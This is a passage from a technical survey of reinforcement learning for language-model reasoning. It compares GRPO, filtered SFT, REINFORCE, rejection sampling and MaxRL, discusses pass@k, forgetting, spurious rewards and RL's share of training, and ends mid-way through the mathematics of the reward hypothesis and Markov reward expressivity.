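| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.2 | 42.4 | 76.9 | 70.8 |
| Filtered SFT, correct responses only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Filtered SFT, wrong responses only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |
| Filtered SFT, both | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |

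On GSM8K, filtered SFT trained on both right and wrong responses scored within 2 points of GRPO. This was also true of larger models, with filtered SFT scoring 83.7% to GRPO's 82.4% on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct and 91.5% to 92.1% on Qwen3-8B. The methods differed more on Countdown. With the larger Qwen2.5 model, GRPO led by 5.5 points, more than chance would usually produce on a test of about 1,000 problems, and filtered SFT scored another 12 points lower without the wrong responses.

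The methods differed most on problems outside the training data. Samineni and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K and tested it on MATH-500, a harder set. The model scored 40.8% before training. GRPO lowered that to 34.0%, while filtered SFT on both kinds of response raised it to 49.4%. A gap of 15 points would be surprising if the two methods were equivalent in practice.

The experiment is also a narrower comparison than "RL against SFT". The filtered SFT used fresh responses from the current model, corrected for outdated probabilities, clipped the ratios and skipped groups that were all right or all wrong. It differed from GRPO mainly in using constant weights and no KL penalty. Some of the gains may also reflect better answer formatting. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct had already been fine-tuned for mathematics, yet its listed score before training was 0.07%, so its answers were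 probably not in the form the checker expected.

### Why responses get longer

DeepSeek presented the growing length of R1-Zero's responses as a sign that the model was learning to solve problems by thinking for longer. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to GRPO's division by response length, which weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong response. The same division favors short responses when the answer is correct, because each token gets more credit.

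Their Countdown run with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fits this account. Under GRPO, correct responses became only slightly longer, while wrong ones got shorter at first and then much longer. Filtered SFT on both kinds of response showed the same pattern. When the team trained only on correct responses, the wrong ones stayed about as long as the correct ones.

It is less clear that this explains R1-Zero. The objective in *DeepSeek-R1* uses one ratio for the whole response and does not divide by length, although the one in *DeepSeekMath* does divide by length. If DeepSeek's code followed the *DeepSeek-R1* formula, the bias that Samineni and colleagues describe would have been absent. DeepSeek also mentions a different influence on length. PPO usually applies the KL penalty to every token, which discourages long responses, and GRPO's separate penalty removes this effect.

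There is some evidence that the extra length helped R1-Zero. After 8,200 updates, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and accuracy rose sharply. Samineni and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens, which left their models little room for the long checking and backtracking seen in R1-Zero. Both explanations could be right. Dividing by response length may make wrong answers longer in some systems, and longer reasoning may also help models reach correct ones.

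### The objective behind each method

Davis and Recht (2025) make a more exact comparison in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. They show that, with rewards of 1 and 0, each of these methods performs gradient ascent on the average over questions of some increasing function h(p). Since ∇h(p) = h′(p)∇p, the methods differ only in the weight h′(p) they give each question.

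The probability p is the sum of π(y | x) over all correct responses. With R as the reward, the logarithm identity behind REINFORCE gives

∇p = E[R ∇ln π(y | x)].

This is the REINFORCE gradient itself, so for REINFORCE h(p) = p and the weight is always 1.

Rejection sampling averages ∇ln π over the correct responses alone. That divides the expression above by the probability of being correct:

E[∇ln π(y | x), given R = 1] = ∇p / p = ∇ln p.

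Here h is the logarithm and the weight is 1/p.

GRPO subtracts the average reward, which is p, and divides by the standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a reward of 1 or 0. Subtracting p does not change the expected gradient, so

E[(R − p) ∇ln π(y | x)] / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p).

The table shows how much weight each method gives to a question that the model answers correctly 10%, 50% or 90% of the time.

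| Method | h(p) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | ln p | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 |

The logarithm and arcsine are limits for large groups of responses, and the derivations leave out clipping, the KL penalty and division by length.

For a single question, the choice of h doesn't change the goal, because raising p raises all three functions. The choice matters when improvements on different questions compete. Suppose an update could raise the success rate on one question from 10% to 20% or on another from 50% to 65%. Under REINFORCE, the second improvement gives the larger gain, 0.15 against 0.10. Under rejection sampling, the first does, 0.69 against 0.26. Under GRPO, the two are close, with 0.30 for the second and 0.28 for the first. A model flexible enough to answer every question perfectly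 would maximise all three functions.

Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any h to plain p, and compare the debate over GRPO and REINFORCE to one over which loss function to use for classification. They also observe that the updates look like supervised learning except that the model being trained generates the outputs. Because of this difference, the training run is a search as well as a series of weighted supervised updates. For a question with the stored answer 102, a developer could run SFT on "102", but nobody has written down the reasoning that would lead this model to it. The model has to find that reasoning by sampling, and if it never produces a correct answer, it has nothing to learn from.

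### Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning

The weight of 1/p has a familiar meaning. In ordinary supervised classification, developers maximise the logarithm of the probability of the right label, which is called maximum likelihood. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue that RLVR should have the same goal and that developers maximise p only because they cannot differentiate through the sampling of responses. Their method, MaxRL, starts from the series

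ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Each power (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail. Ordinary RL keeps the first term, and MaxRL keeps the first T terms, which gives each question a weight of

(1 − (1 − p)ᵀ) / p.

At a success rate of 10%, the weight is 1 for T = 1, 3.4 for T = 4 and 8.1 for T = 16, and it approaches 10 as T grows. Extra attempts only reduce the noise in the gradient in REINFORCE, while in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to maximum likelihood.

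The basic MaxRL estimate averages the gradients of the successful responses, as rejection sampling on fresh responses does. The practical version subtracts the average gradient of all the responses to reduce noise. With one success in four attempts, the correct response gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. MaxRL therefore makes it hard to draw a sharp line between supervised and policy-gradient methods, because it is a policy-gradient method derived from the supervised objective.

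In image classification, where exact maximum likelihood can be computed for comparison, REINFORCE made almost no progress on the ImageNet dataset even with 1,024 guesses per image, while MaxRL came close to ordinary supervised training as the number of guesses rose. On a million computer-generated mazes, MaxRL with four attempts per maze beat RLOO with 128. When a small language model was trained repeatedly on GSM8K, its accuracy peaked after about 10 passes through the data with GRPO or RLOO. MaxRL overtook both after about 30 passes and kept improving.

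The fuller version of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also reports runs with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main tests. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, it needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer attempts than GRPO. These results suggest that the weighting can matter more than Davis and Recht's comparison with loss functions might imply. The method assumes rewards of 1 and 0. It also assumes fresh responses for every update, so it does not yet cover the reuse of older batches that large training systems depend on.

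### Policy gradients as random search

Recht was sceptical of policy gradients long before language models made them popular. In a 2018 blog post, *The Policy of Truth*, Recht called the method "random search dressed up in mathematical symbols and lingo". A policy gradient method tries an action and receives a reward, but the reward doesn't show which way to change the action to improve it. Recht's example is a search for a hidden point in d dimensions, where the reward is minus the squared distance to the point. The size of the typical gradient estimate grows roughly as d to the power 1.5, so the search becomes very noisy in high dimensions. Subtracting a million from every reward doesn't change which action is best, but it slows the basic method by a factor of about a million.

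Damek Davis works through a similar problem in *Getting the hang of policy gradients by reframing optimization as RL*. A program draws a number from a bell curve and receives a reward of 1 if the number is within 0.5 of a target, and 0 otherwise. The curve starts centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and the target is 5, so only about 1% of the first draws earn the reward. For a long time the curve mostly widens. Once successes become common, it moves to the target and narrows.

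RLVR avoids some of these difficulties, because GRPO's group average removes any constant added to the rewards and a pretrained model's first guesses are often good. Recht predicted that a much simpler algorithm would match any successful policy gradient, and this has partly held up, since rejection sampling comes close to GRPO. His broader advice to avoid policy gradients has not held up, since openly documented reasoning recipes still rely on them. Calling the method random search is a complaint about its efficiency and doesn't rule it out as reinforcement learning, which Sutton and Barto describe as learning through trial-and-error search.

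### Credit within a response

Samineni and colleagues' strongest point is that GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit. Some researchers reply that the tokens still end up with different credit once all the updates are combined.

Cancellation is one way this can happen. Suppose four responses to a question begin with the same token and only one is correct. Under GRPO, the shared token gets one push of +1.73 and three of −0.58, which sum to zero if we ignore division by length. Tokens found only in the correct response keep their full positive push. SFT on the correct response alone would also raise the shared token's probability, so the wrong responses help identify which tokens mattered. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) measures a token's value by comparing expected rewards with that token and with the alternatives. Over repeated GRPO updates on one batch,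 the gap in value between the tokens that training boosted and those it suppressed kept widening.

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, propose a more ambitious explanation. Attention lets each position in a language model draw on the internal states of earlier positions, so during training the gradient signal from later tokens flows back to those earlier states. They argue that this signal approximates the value gradient, the direction in which a small change to the present state would most increase the expected return. On this view, a method without a value network still uses some information about value.

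The proof is exact only in an idealised setting where the process that generates the text is smooth, random noise is added to each action, and clipping is inactive. Real language models choose discrete tokens, and no gradient passes through that choice. Asadulaev and colleagues show that this loses at most a constant times √(H / ln V), where H measures the model's uncertainty about the next token and V is the size of the vocabulary, so little is lost when the model is nearly certain of the next token. They also predict that RL will help most when a model has a clear value signal and better responses within reach.

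Asadulaev and colleagues tested this on 20 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. The task was to copy a label, A, B, C or D, and the reward was the probability the model gave to the right label. The predicted gain from RL had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the actual gain. This is modest support, and they describe the setting as partly toy-like. The answer was a single token, so the test could not show whether the signal assigns credit across a long chain of reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, it explains how equal weights can still teach a model which steps matter, but it would explain this for filtered SFT too, because the backward flow through attention also takes place there.

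Other researchers want to assign credit to individual tokens explicitly. *VIMPO* (2026) describes a method that infers the value at each point in a response from how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model. It sets the value at the end of the response to zero and estimates the value at the start from a group of attempts, so it needs no separate value network. The derivation in "RL in Name Only?" would not apply to this method because different tokens can receive different credit.

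### Wrong answers and fresh samples

Ordinary SFT does not use wrong answers or sample new responses from the model. Xiong and colleagues measured what wrong answers add by training two models on the same mathematics problems, with four responses to each problem. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests. RAFT++ is rejection sampling with PPO's ratio and clipping, and Reinforce-Rej is REINFORCE without the questions whose responses were all right or all wrong.

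| Method | Learns from wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Yes | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Rejection sampling nearly matched GRPO. Although plain REINFORCE also learned from wrong answers, it did worse than RAFT++. Xiong and colleagues attributed this to questions on which every response was wrong. Their version of REINFORCE had no baseline, so it made all the responses to such a question less likely, with no correct response to reinforce. GRPO gives these responses an advantage of zero, and the team found that this accounted for most of its lead over REINFORCE. Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO also does, made little difference.

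Wrong answers helped more as training went on. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 rounds, but its responses soon became less varied, so it found fewer new solutions and GRPO overtook it.

*DeepSeekMath* tested the value of fresh samples by comparing two versions of rejection sampling on a model of 1.3 billion parameters. Both used the same rule to accept correct answers, but one drew all its responses from the starting model and the other drew them from the current model. They did about equally well at first, when the current model was still much like the starting one. Later in training, the version that used the current model's responses was clearly ahead.

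## What does a model gain by learning from its own outputs?

Online training keeps drawing new responses from the current model, while offline training uses a fixed collection. Online training is more expensive because developers have to generate and score text throughout the run. In preference training, there are good theoretical reasons to expect it to have no advantage over offline training.

### Why online training should not help

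In robotics, the usual argument for online training is that a learner needs to experience its own mistakes. A driving program that has only copied recordings of good driving won't know what to do when it drifts towards the kerb. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) observes that this argument does not obviously apply to text. A language model can only add tokens, so it cannot replace a bad sentence with the one it should have written. A reasoning model can write that it has made a mistake and start again, but a model writing a short summary normally doesn't.

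Another problem is that a reward model's scores cannot contain any information about people's preferences that was not already in the comparisons used to train it. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Swamy and colleagues proved that, under idealised assumptions, RLHF and DPO are equivalent for any number of comparisons if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions.

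They then tested the prediction on summaries of Reddit posts, using language models from the Pythia series. To rule out differences between algorithms, they used DPO for both kinds of training. The offline version trained directly on people's comparisons. For the online version, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, drew 25 summaries of each post from the policy, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest-scoring one. GPT-4o judged the results. The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the lead stayed about the same when they used only a fraction of the comparisons. Online training even improved a model already trained with offline DPO, with no new human data.

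### Checking is simpler than generating

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for this gap. A second pass through the offline data did not close the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the optimisation easier. Online training still helped when all the original comparisons came from a single model, so the benefit did not depend on varied data. Reward models ranked new summaries more accurately than policies trained on the same comparisons did, but they were also more accurate on familiar summaries, and that advantage needed explaining too.

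They favour the explanation that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. To check a route through a maze, a program only has to confirm that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. To produce a route, the program has to work out which way to turn in every cell. If the rule for judging is simpler, a network can learn it from fewer comparisons, and RL can then search for a policy that does well under it. Offline training has to learn the more complicated policy directly. This is compatible with the equivalence theorem because networks tend to learn simple functions first, so training the reward model in effect searches a smaller set of possibilities.

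If this is right, online training should lose its advantage when checking is as hard as generating. The team tested two such cases. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and online training raised the win rate by about 1 point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary. Computing this score requires the human summary, so a network that could compute it could also output that summary. Online training brought no improvement here, although another pass of offline training helped slightly.

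The two-word result could also be explained by coverage, since a fixed dataset covers more of the possible responses when they are short. The ROUGE-L result is harder to explain that way. Both tests involved summarisation with fairly small models, so the explanation based on the gap between checking and generating is promising but not yet well tested on long reasoning problems, where that gap should be larger.

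### Forgetting

Training on a new task can make a model worse at old ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under RL and SFT. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For RL they used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on unrelated tasks. As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on the unrelated tasks hardly changed, while those of the SFT models fell substantially, especially when the new task was mathematics.

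The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model on the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

RL tends to keep this divergence small because it reweights responses the model already gives. In the image experiment, a network had to show whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and it could answer an even image with any even digit. Suppose that, for one even image, the network gives "4" a probability of 0.60, "8" 0.18, "0" 0.02 and the odd digits 0.20 in total. Dropping the odd answers and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 gives 0.75, 0.225 and 0.025. This is the closest always-correct distribution to the original, with a KL divergence of −ln 0.8, or 0.22.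 An SFT dataset might instead label the image "0". A network that learned to always give that answer would also be correct, but its KL divergence from the original would be −ln 0.02, or 3.9.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that policy gradients converge to the correct policy closest to the starting model, under conditions that real networks may not meet. Their theorem uses KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, though both directions predicted it well.

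Song Lai and colleagues had suggested that RL causes less forgetting because the model learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry questions. Fine-tuning a model only on its own freshly sampled correct responses worked much like GRPO, while an offline method that used wrong answers caused roughly as much forgetting as SFT. In the image experiment, SFT caused less forgetting than RL when the team chose the correct labels closest to the original model's outputs. The reduction in forgetting therefore comes from the responses the model learns from, and a developer who can find suitable responses another way does not need RL to get it.

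### Pass@k

RL makes models more likely to answer correctly, but it is harder to tell whether they can solve anything they could not solve before. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, a model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

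| Attempts per problem | Pass@k before RL | Pass@k after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

RL has quadrupled the single-attempt score, but the model has lost a problem it could once solve with enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images. In mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with their RL-trained versions. The RL-trained versions scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1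 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

A model given many attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 very hard problems it answered correctly, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On the two problems they checked, the base model also gave high probability to the RL model's responses. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's responses, did raise the whole pass@k curve.

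A smaller test gave a similar result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. The study also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning.

### Longer training and larger models

*Steepest Paths First* (2026) describes two replies to Yue and colleagues. ProRL, a 2025 project at Nvidia, reported lasting gains in pass@k after long training on several subjects. Wen and colleagues reported lasting gains when a judge also had to approve the reasoning. In the 100-step runs in *Steepest Paths First*, RL raised this stricter score by 36 points at k = 192, but only with a prompt that suppressed the base model's thinking. Most of that gain restored abilities the base model already showed when the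 prompt let it think.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives another reason for caution about claims of new abilities. Suppose a solution needs 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so no feasible test would show it succeeding, although every step is within its range. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem 36% of the time. Pass@k is therefore a poor guide to what RL can add, since RL can make a practically impossible problem solvable by making familiar steps reliable. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise warns against treating pass@k as a perfect measure of a base model's abilities.

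Recent training runs have followed different patterns. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on RL with a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that in a run with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

Some of the gain in pass@1 comes from finishing more answers within the length limit. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. Each model made eight attempts at every problem, with a limit on answer length. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from finishing more or fewer answers within the limit. When the starting models had enough tokens, the RL models gained mainly by being right more often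 on problems that both could finish.

Yang also counted the points an RL model earned on problems that its starting model got wrong in all eight finished attempts, then subtracted the points the starting model earned on problems that the RL model always got wrong in the same way. The net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, just 3.5% remained in that group after more sampling and a reading of the solutions.

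Yang's starting models were already reasoning models, and several had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had trained with RL. The study shows that another round of RL rarely expanded the range of problems they could solve, but it doesn't measure how much RL had contributed to their initial reasoning ability.

### New procedures from familiar steps

The strongest evidence that RL can teach a model something new comes from controlled experiments. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training tasks were difficult but not out of reach.

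In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a few solutions from a teacher before each round of RL, to help them solve harder problems. This raised average pass@256 across five models by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions may account for much of that difference, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of RL alone.

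In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small network from scratch, so they knew everything it had learned from. The network had to shrink a string of letters to a single target letter by applying rewriting rules. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The network had 256 tokens to write out its steps, which was too few for the harder strings. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter.

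During RL the network began to combine rules, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a", although it had seen only single rules in pretraining. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained network solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, but after RL it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Fine-tuning on the network's own correct responses improved it faster at first but then levelled off. Some correct responses contained invalid moves, which the network learned to repeat during fine-tuning. GRPO also penalised those moves when they appeared in failed attempts.

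The team repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logical circuits. They first taught it to remove one gate at a time, then trained it with GRPO. The trained model solved 57 of 160 problems within 16 attempts, although these problems were too long to solve by removing one gate at a time. The starting model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also learned a shortcut that training had never required. It replaced "X or (Y xor Y)" with "X", which is valid because "Y xor Y" is always false, and did so correctly on seven of nine test circuits.

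In both experiments, the token limit made the problems hard. With a higher limit, the starting models might have solved some of them one step at a time. The results therefore show that RL can go beyond choosing among a model's existing solutions and create shorter procedures that the starting model practically never produces, but not that it can teach a model an elementary step it lacks.

### Spurious rewards

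If RL mainly draws out what a model can already do, RL may not need a good reward. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that in 2025 Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models on random or incorrect rewards, and the models' accuracy still rose substantially. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three such rewards. One is decided by a coin toss, another gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to right ones, and the third rewards answers that match the model's most common wrong answer.

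A random reward should have no effect on average. If r does not depend on the response, then

E[r ∇ln π(y | x)] = E[r] × E[∇ln π(y | x)] = 0,

because the probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1. The improvement must therefore come from something this equation leaves out, such as clipping or chance variation in a finite run.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* blames data contamination, meaning that test problems had appeared in the model's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* similarly argues that RL can activate shortcuts to memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipped updates on random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. Its researchers believe their training data did not overlap with Qwen's.

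The result resembles that of the translation experiment in which Choshen and colleagues replaced the reward with a constant. These experiments show that a higher benchmark score, especially from a Qwen mathematics model, doesn't prove that the model learned from its reward, though they don't show that correct rewards are useless.

### Changing a few tokens

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, argue that RL teaches models to choose among options they already have. They compared three Qwen base models with four RL-trained versions, token by token, on mathematics problems. In each pair, the two models' top choices differed at only 1–4% of positions, mostly where the base model was uncertain. The RL model's choice fell outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12% of positions.

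When the team replaced the base model's token with the RL model's wherever the two disagreed, the base model matched the RL model's accuracy exactly. Both models always chose their most probable token, so correcting every disagreement was bound to reproduce the RL model's answer.

A small share of tokens can also make a large difference. In a 1,000-token solution, 2% is 20 tokens. Five options at each token give about 95 trillion combinations, most of which may not lead to a correct answer. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) also traces the effect of RL to a few decisions, but describes them as decisions the base model would not make.

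Akgül and colleagues achieved scores similar to RL's at a much lower cost with a method called ReasonMaxxer. It samples 20 solutions to each of 50 problems from the base model and trains only on the tokens where that model was uncertain, at a cost of $4 to $25 per model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way averaged 47.2% across six mathematics tests, compared with 48.5% for an RL run that cost about $6,300. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 44.0%, compared with 43.6% for an RL run that cost about $103,000.

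Akgül and colleagues' method scores the model's own attempts and weights them by the same formula as GRPO's advantages. This makes it close to a policy gradient run on a single batch, though they call it RL-free. It raised the smallest Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on one test from 29.8% to 50.2%, but only to 39.8% when training left out the wrong answers. The experiment suggests that these models can get most of the benefit from a small amount of evaluative feedback, without repeated online sampling. It does not test whether that would be enough for much longer training or harder problems.

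### How much of a model comes from RL?

RL used to be a small part of training. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train V3 and about 147,000 more for R1-Zero and R1 together, about 5% of the total. The leading American laboratories don't publish the split for their current models. Informal guesses are that RL takes about a fifth of training compute, though some people think it could be more than half.

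A model learns much less from each token in RL than in pretraining. In pretraining, each token of text is a target for the model to predict. In RL, an attempt may run to thousands of tokens, but a pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information about the whole attempt, and only about 0.08 bits on average if the model succeeds 1% of the time. In a 2025 interview, Karpathy complained that RL takes a single number from the end of a long attempt and applies it to every token, including those in the mistaken steps.

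Byrnes concludes that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation, by which he means pretraining and SFT. He compares imitation with RL by how much each raises the chance of success. Suppose random text has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of solving a task, a model trained by imitation solves it 0.1% of the time, and RL raises that to 90%. Imitation has then doubled the chance of success about 322 times, and RL about 10 times. Byrnes also points out that models' written reasoning is still mostly readable, although rewards for final answers do nothing to keep it that way, and that companies still pay for expert examples to imitate.

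Others describe the same systems as RL models initialised from a text predictor. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is of little use for most work, so the last ten doublings may matter more to a user than the first 322. Much of what pretraining supplies is also irrelevant to any given task. Byrnes accepts that RL is very important in practice. His count is a good guide to where a model's knowledge comes from, but a poor measure of how much RL changes its behaviour.

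The mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026 have not settled the matter. Byrnes notes that mathematicians can understand the ones he has examined with existing concepts, whereas AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, built its own knowledge of Go and chess from play. But a proof can be new even when every step is familiar, as the 20-step example suggests. The leading American laboratories have not released the pretrained models behind their systems, so outside researchers cannot measure how often those models would have found the same proofs without RL.

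## Can every goal be written as a reward?

Training can raise any score that a program or a judge returns, so its usefulness depends partly on which goals people can turn into a score. Many RL researchers assume that they can do this for every goal. Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022), a set of McGill University lecture slides, reproduces. It holds that any goal or purpose can be treated as maximising the total reward an agent can expect to receive, where each reward is a scalar, or single number. If the hypothesis is true, every goal has a reward whose expected total is highest for the behavior that serves the goal best.

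### "Reward is enough"

The reward hypothesis is about whether a number can express a goal. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made a stronger claim, in an article called "Reward is enough", about what an agent would learn by pursuing that number. They proposed that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximise the reward an agent gets from its environment. McGill University's course slides, also titled *Reward is Enough*, reproduce the article's example of a squirrel. To minimise its hunger, the squirrel needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find the ones it has buried, and social intelligence to stop other animals from stealing them. A simple reward in a rich enough world might therefore produce many abilities.

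TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the thesis so vague that it was almost meaningless and said the article offered no specific evidence. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a direct response, objected to relying on a single number. The slides themselves are subtitled "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough", which drops the word "reward".

The slides also include the argument that predicting the next word may not produce purposeful conversation, and that maximising reward could produce richer language. But language models learned to write by prediction before developers added rewards. This gives the thesis little support but doesn't refute it, since the thesis is only that reward would be sufficient.

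### A task that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined the reward hypothesis mathematically in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagined a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards alone. One way to define a task is as a set of acceptable policies. At a minimum, the rewards must then give every acceptable policy a higher expected return than every unacceptable one. They considered only Markov rewards, which can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but on nothing earlier.

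Their main counterexample has only two states. A robot passes through two rooms and presses either a red or a blue button in each. Alice wants it to press different colours, in either order. The reward for a press is x in the first room and y in the second, with subscript R for red and B for blue. The last column gives the returns if Alice sets x_R and y_B to 1 and the other two rewards to 0.

| Buttons pressed | Acceptable | Return | Example |
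|---|---|---|---|
| Red, blue | Yes | x_R + y_B | 2 |
| Blue, red | Yes | x_B + y_R | 0 |
| Red, red | No | x_R + y_R | 1 |
| Blue, blue | No | x_B + y_B | 1 |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, so no choice of rewards can give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones. Discounting multiplies the second room's rewards by γ but leaves the two totals equal. This happens because the reward in the second room cannot depend on which button the robot pressed in the first. The same problem arises if Alice wants a robot on a grid to keep moving in one direction and doesn't mind which.

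A simpler counterexample involves a room the robot never enters. If Alice accepts only the policy that would press red there, no reward can separate it from the policy that would press blue, because the two policies behave identically. This failure is harmless, since the choice never affects anything.

To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies may not resemble people's goals, so the experiment doesn't show how often a designer would meet the problem. The team also found an efficient way to construct a reward whenever one exists. A policy's expected return is a sum of the rewards, weighted by how often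 the policy takes each action in each state. Alice's requirements therefore become linear inequalities, which a standard program can solve.

### Five conditions on preferences

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They defined a goal by preferences between outcomes, where an outcome is a whole history of what the agent observed and did, or a lottery over such histories. They proved that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem.

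| Axiom | Requirement | A goal that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good | Serving justice and mercy, if the two cannot be compared |
| Transitivity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C | Any goal whose preferences run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change their order | Earning as much as possible while keeping average risk below a limit |
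| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Avoiding any chance of a death before considering convenience |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step | Pressing different buttons in two rooms |

The fifth axiom is what makes the reward Markov. The first four provide a utility u for every history, and the empty history can have a utility of 0. If t is a step and A and B are two possible futures, the fifth axiom gives

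u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

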